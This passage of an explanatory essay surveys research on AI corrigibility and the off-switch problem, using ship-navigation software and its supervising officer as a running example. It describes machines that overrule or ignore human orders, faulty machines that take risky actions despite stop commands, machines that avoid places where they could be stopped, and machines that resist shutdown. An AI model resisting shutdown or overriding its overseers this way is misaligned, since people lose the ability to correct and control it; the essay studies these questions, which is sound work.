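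An assistant that heard her answer and then made the choice itself would do at least as well on average as one that never asked, because it could ignore answers it had good reason to doubt. The table applies this to the second manoeuvre, which has a 0.9 chance of being good.

| Supervisor's error rate | Act without asking | Give her a veto | Hear her, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 9 | 9 |
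| 10% | 7 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 30% | 7 | 5.7 | 7 |

When the supervisor objects, the software has to decide whether the manoeuvre is bad or she is mistaken. If she errs 10% of the time, a manoeuvre she objects to is equally likely to be good or bad, but the loss from a bad one would be twice the gain from a good one, so the software stops. If she errs 30% of the time, about four in five of her objections are to good manoeuvres, so it goes ahead. The software switches from stopping to going ahead at an error rate of 2/11, which is also where a veto stops being worthwhile.

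Above that rate, no answer she gives will change what the ship does, even though the software consults her and weighs her view correctly. An officer may therefore go from adviser to observer just because the software has improved, without anyone removing her from the role.

Letting her say how sure she is could restore it. Suppose she is sure in half of cases and errs in 10% of them, and is guessing in the other half and errs in 50%, so that she errs in 30% overall. If she marks which answers are guesses, the software can act on her objections when she is sure and ignore them when she is guessing, which raises the average result from 7 to 7.45. This works only if her confidence reflects her accuracy, and for some of the Storfjorden officers it did not.

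Neth adds that even the guarantee for hearing an answer holds only under certain conditions. A machine that gives special weight to the worst outcome, as some designers might want, may choose not to hear evidence that could mislead it.

### Orders as evidence

A yes or no to one proposal gives the software little to learn from. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a series of orders to a machine that can follow each order or do something else. In this formal version of the advisory role, the machine treats the orders as evidence of what she wants, so an order can change what the machine does even when the machine doesn't follow it.

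In their model, every action has measurable features. For a ship, these might be the minutes a manoeuvre loses and the distance at which it passes other vessels. The value of an action a is a weighted sum of its features:

R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

The φs are the features, and the θs are weights that represent how much the human cares about each one. Only she knows the weights. She may give a poor order, but a good one is more likely. The machine estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best according to its estimate.

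Milli and colleagues compare this machine with one that obeys every order. They define the machine's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage" as the average extra value it achieves compared with always obeying. A machine that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a machine can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

If the machine's model of the human is correct, the ideal machine never does worse on average than the obedient one, because it can always choose to obey. The ideal machine obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose an officer has passed other ships at half a mile or more on nine nights, and on the tenth, when she is tired, orders a turn that would pass a ship at 0.1 miles. Her earlier orders are evidence that she wants more room, so the ideal machine could turn further than she asked, while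 the obedient one would carry out the mistaken order.

The more erratic a person's orders are, the more the machine eventually gains by disobeying them, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants, because erratic orders are weaker evidence. The machine would therefore have the least basis for overruling her early on, when it has received few orders.

#### When the model of the human is wrong

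The result can reverse if the machine's list of features is incomplete. In simulations with a human who cared about ten features, Milli and colleagues gave some machines too few features and others too many. Machines with missing features were less obedient than they should have been and could do worse than a machine that always obeyed. Machines with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than the machine that always obeyed.

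The officer who has seen the dim lights of fishing boats is an example of why missing features matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software considers only delay and passing distance, and assumes that she wants less delay and more distance. If the ship turns behind the ferry, it loses one minute and passes the ferry at 0.8 miles. If it slows down, it loses three minutes and passes at 0.6 miles. Turning is better on both counts, so no weights could make slowing down the best choice. The software will treat her order to slow down as a mistake, however often she gives it.

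A third feature could represent how poorly the cameras cover the water ahead. If the turn leads into poorly covered water, the software can attribute her order to a preference for avoiding such water, and may follow it. Extra features make a machine more obedient because it can attribute more of the orders it receives to a preference.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The machine obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulations. For each order, it estimates the weights from that order alone and works out which action those weights favour. If this action often differs from the one the human ordered, the machine is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. The test relies on the machine choosing the weights that make the orders most likely, because a machine that estimates this way nearly always obeys a first order that some set of weights could justify.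 In the simulations, machines with missing features did better with the test than without it.

Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

### Facts that only one side knows

The off-switch game and Milli and colleagues' model mainly concern what the human wants rather than facts about the world, such as the presence of the fishing boats. Garber and colleagues extend the off-switch game to cases in which the human and the machine each observe something the other does not. They find that the machine should sometimes act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and both have the same aims.

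In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version its deletion program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the human doesn't know which program it has. She has to refuse on the old system, where accepting would average −1, but she accepts on the new one, where accepting averages +2. The overall average is 1. The machine does better if it runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one. She then knows that any question is about the new program, so she accepts on the new system and refuses on the old, and the overall average rises to 1.75.

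Software on a ship could do something similar by making small, routine course changes on its own and consulting the officer only about turns that could be dangerous. If she knows the rule that determines when the software consults her, she can infer from being consulted that the turn needs careful thought.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the machine can tell the human everything it observes, some best joint plan has the machine always defer. Conversely, if the human can tell the machine everything she observes, some best joint plan has the machine never defer. In the model, an officer who could report the fishing boats and everything else she saw would lose nothing by giving up her veto, because the software would have all her information as well as its own.

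This is the best theoretical case for making the human an adviser, but it assumes that the software and the officer have exactly the same aims, that both reason perfectly, and that communication takes no time or effort. A real officer may notice that a ferry is behaving oddly but be unable to explain in time what she noticed.

In a variant of the same example, partly improving the human's information about her own system makes the machine ask her less often, even though the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. How often software consults an officer is therefore a poor measure of how well the two work together.

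### Objections to calculated deference

In all these models, the machine defers because its own calculation favours deferring. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people need an off switch most when that calculation is wrong. The off-switch game is based on CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a machine learns a human's aims while trying to serve them.

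In one of Carey's games, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the −50 as +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever she orders, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. No game can gain her more than 2, so her overall average is negative whatever orders she gives.

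A stop command makes no difference if the machine treats it as evidence. The machine may correctly infer that the true value is the one she fears, but its faulty code still converts that value into +54. Further orders cannot correct the error, because the same code processes them all. If the stop command works regardless of the machine's calculation, she can order the safe action and stop any machine that disobeys. She then gains 1 from each working machine and loses nothing to the faulty ones, for an average of 0.9.

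The same objection applies to Milli and colleagues' test for missing features. If a ship's software records "slow down" and "stop" as the same command, it would predict the human's orders perfectly during the test and then slow down whenever the human wanted to stop. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The MASS Code follows the same principle in requiring the override to be independent of the system it controls.

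An independent switch may not be enough if the machine can avoid situations where the switch works. In another of Carey's games, the faulty machine takes a different route and never reaches the point where the human could stop it. Even fairly simple ship software could do something similar. If its designers penalised it for every human intervention, it might come to favour routes with poor radio coverage, where interventions are rare.

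#### Whether a machine can be indifferent to being stopped

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) raised a broader objection in *Corrigibility*, before the off-switch game appeared. They call a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. They argue that uncertainty about human aims does not guarantee this, because the machine may still resist a change to the way it learns those aims. Their deliberately simple example is a machine that tries to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The machine would be willing to learn which drugs work best, but would not let anyone switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

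One proposed way to build a machine that never has an incentive to resist being stopped is to add a compensating term to its score, so that its expected score is the same whether or not someone presses the stop button. The machine then has no incentive to make even a small effort to keep people from pressing the button, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. If it wrote new software for a crane, for example, it would make no effort to ensure that the crane obeyed the stop command.

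The compensation can also encourage the machine to press its own stop button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, its expected score is 5. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The compensation is based on the score in those cases, so the machine's expected score is 10 whichever way the coin lands. Soares and colleagues concluded that no design they knew of met all their requirements.

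#### Replies and later results

One reply is that a machine should sometimes disobey, as the toddler in the car shows. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether such disobedience is desirable, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a flaw, as Carey argues. Neth accepts that a machine can rationally ignore a probable mistake if its initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human aims correctly in advance. If the machine's willingness to defer depends on its initial beliefs about those aims, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

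The two positions are easier to reconcile on a ship than they appear, because Carey's module needs to handle only one command and the software could still treat every other order as evidence. An officer might ask for more room around the ferry and let the software decide how much, while keeping a separate switch for taking control. That switch would have to hand her the rudder and engines instead of just stopping the software, since a moving ship with nobody steering it is dangerous.

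Another reply is to make the machine's uncertainty broad enough to include its own possible faults. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) partly supports this by proving that when the human is not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But uncertainty does not guarantee this, and Carey argues that reasoning about every possible error would take far too much computation.

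Some later work proves that a machine will accept shutdown if certain conditions hold. *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this*, a researcher's online comment on his own 2019 paper, reports a proof that, within stated limits, one design meets six requirements, five of them from Soares and colleagues. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give four conditions under which a machine that learns human aims will never keep running when a vigilant human would have told it to stop. One is that the human never asks for an unnecessary stop. The Storfjorden officers sometimes took over needlessly, which suggests that real supervisors would not meet this condition. Another is that the machine has access to what the human has observed, which fails when its sensors miss fishing boats that the officer can see through the window.
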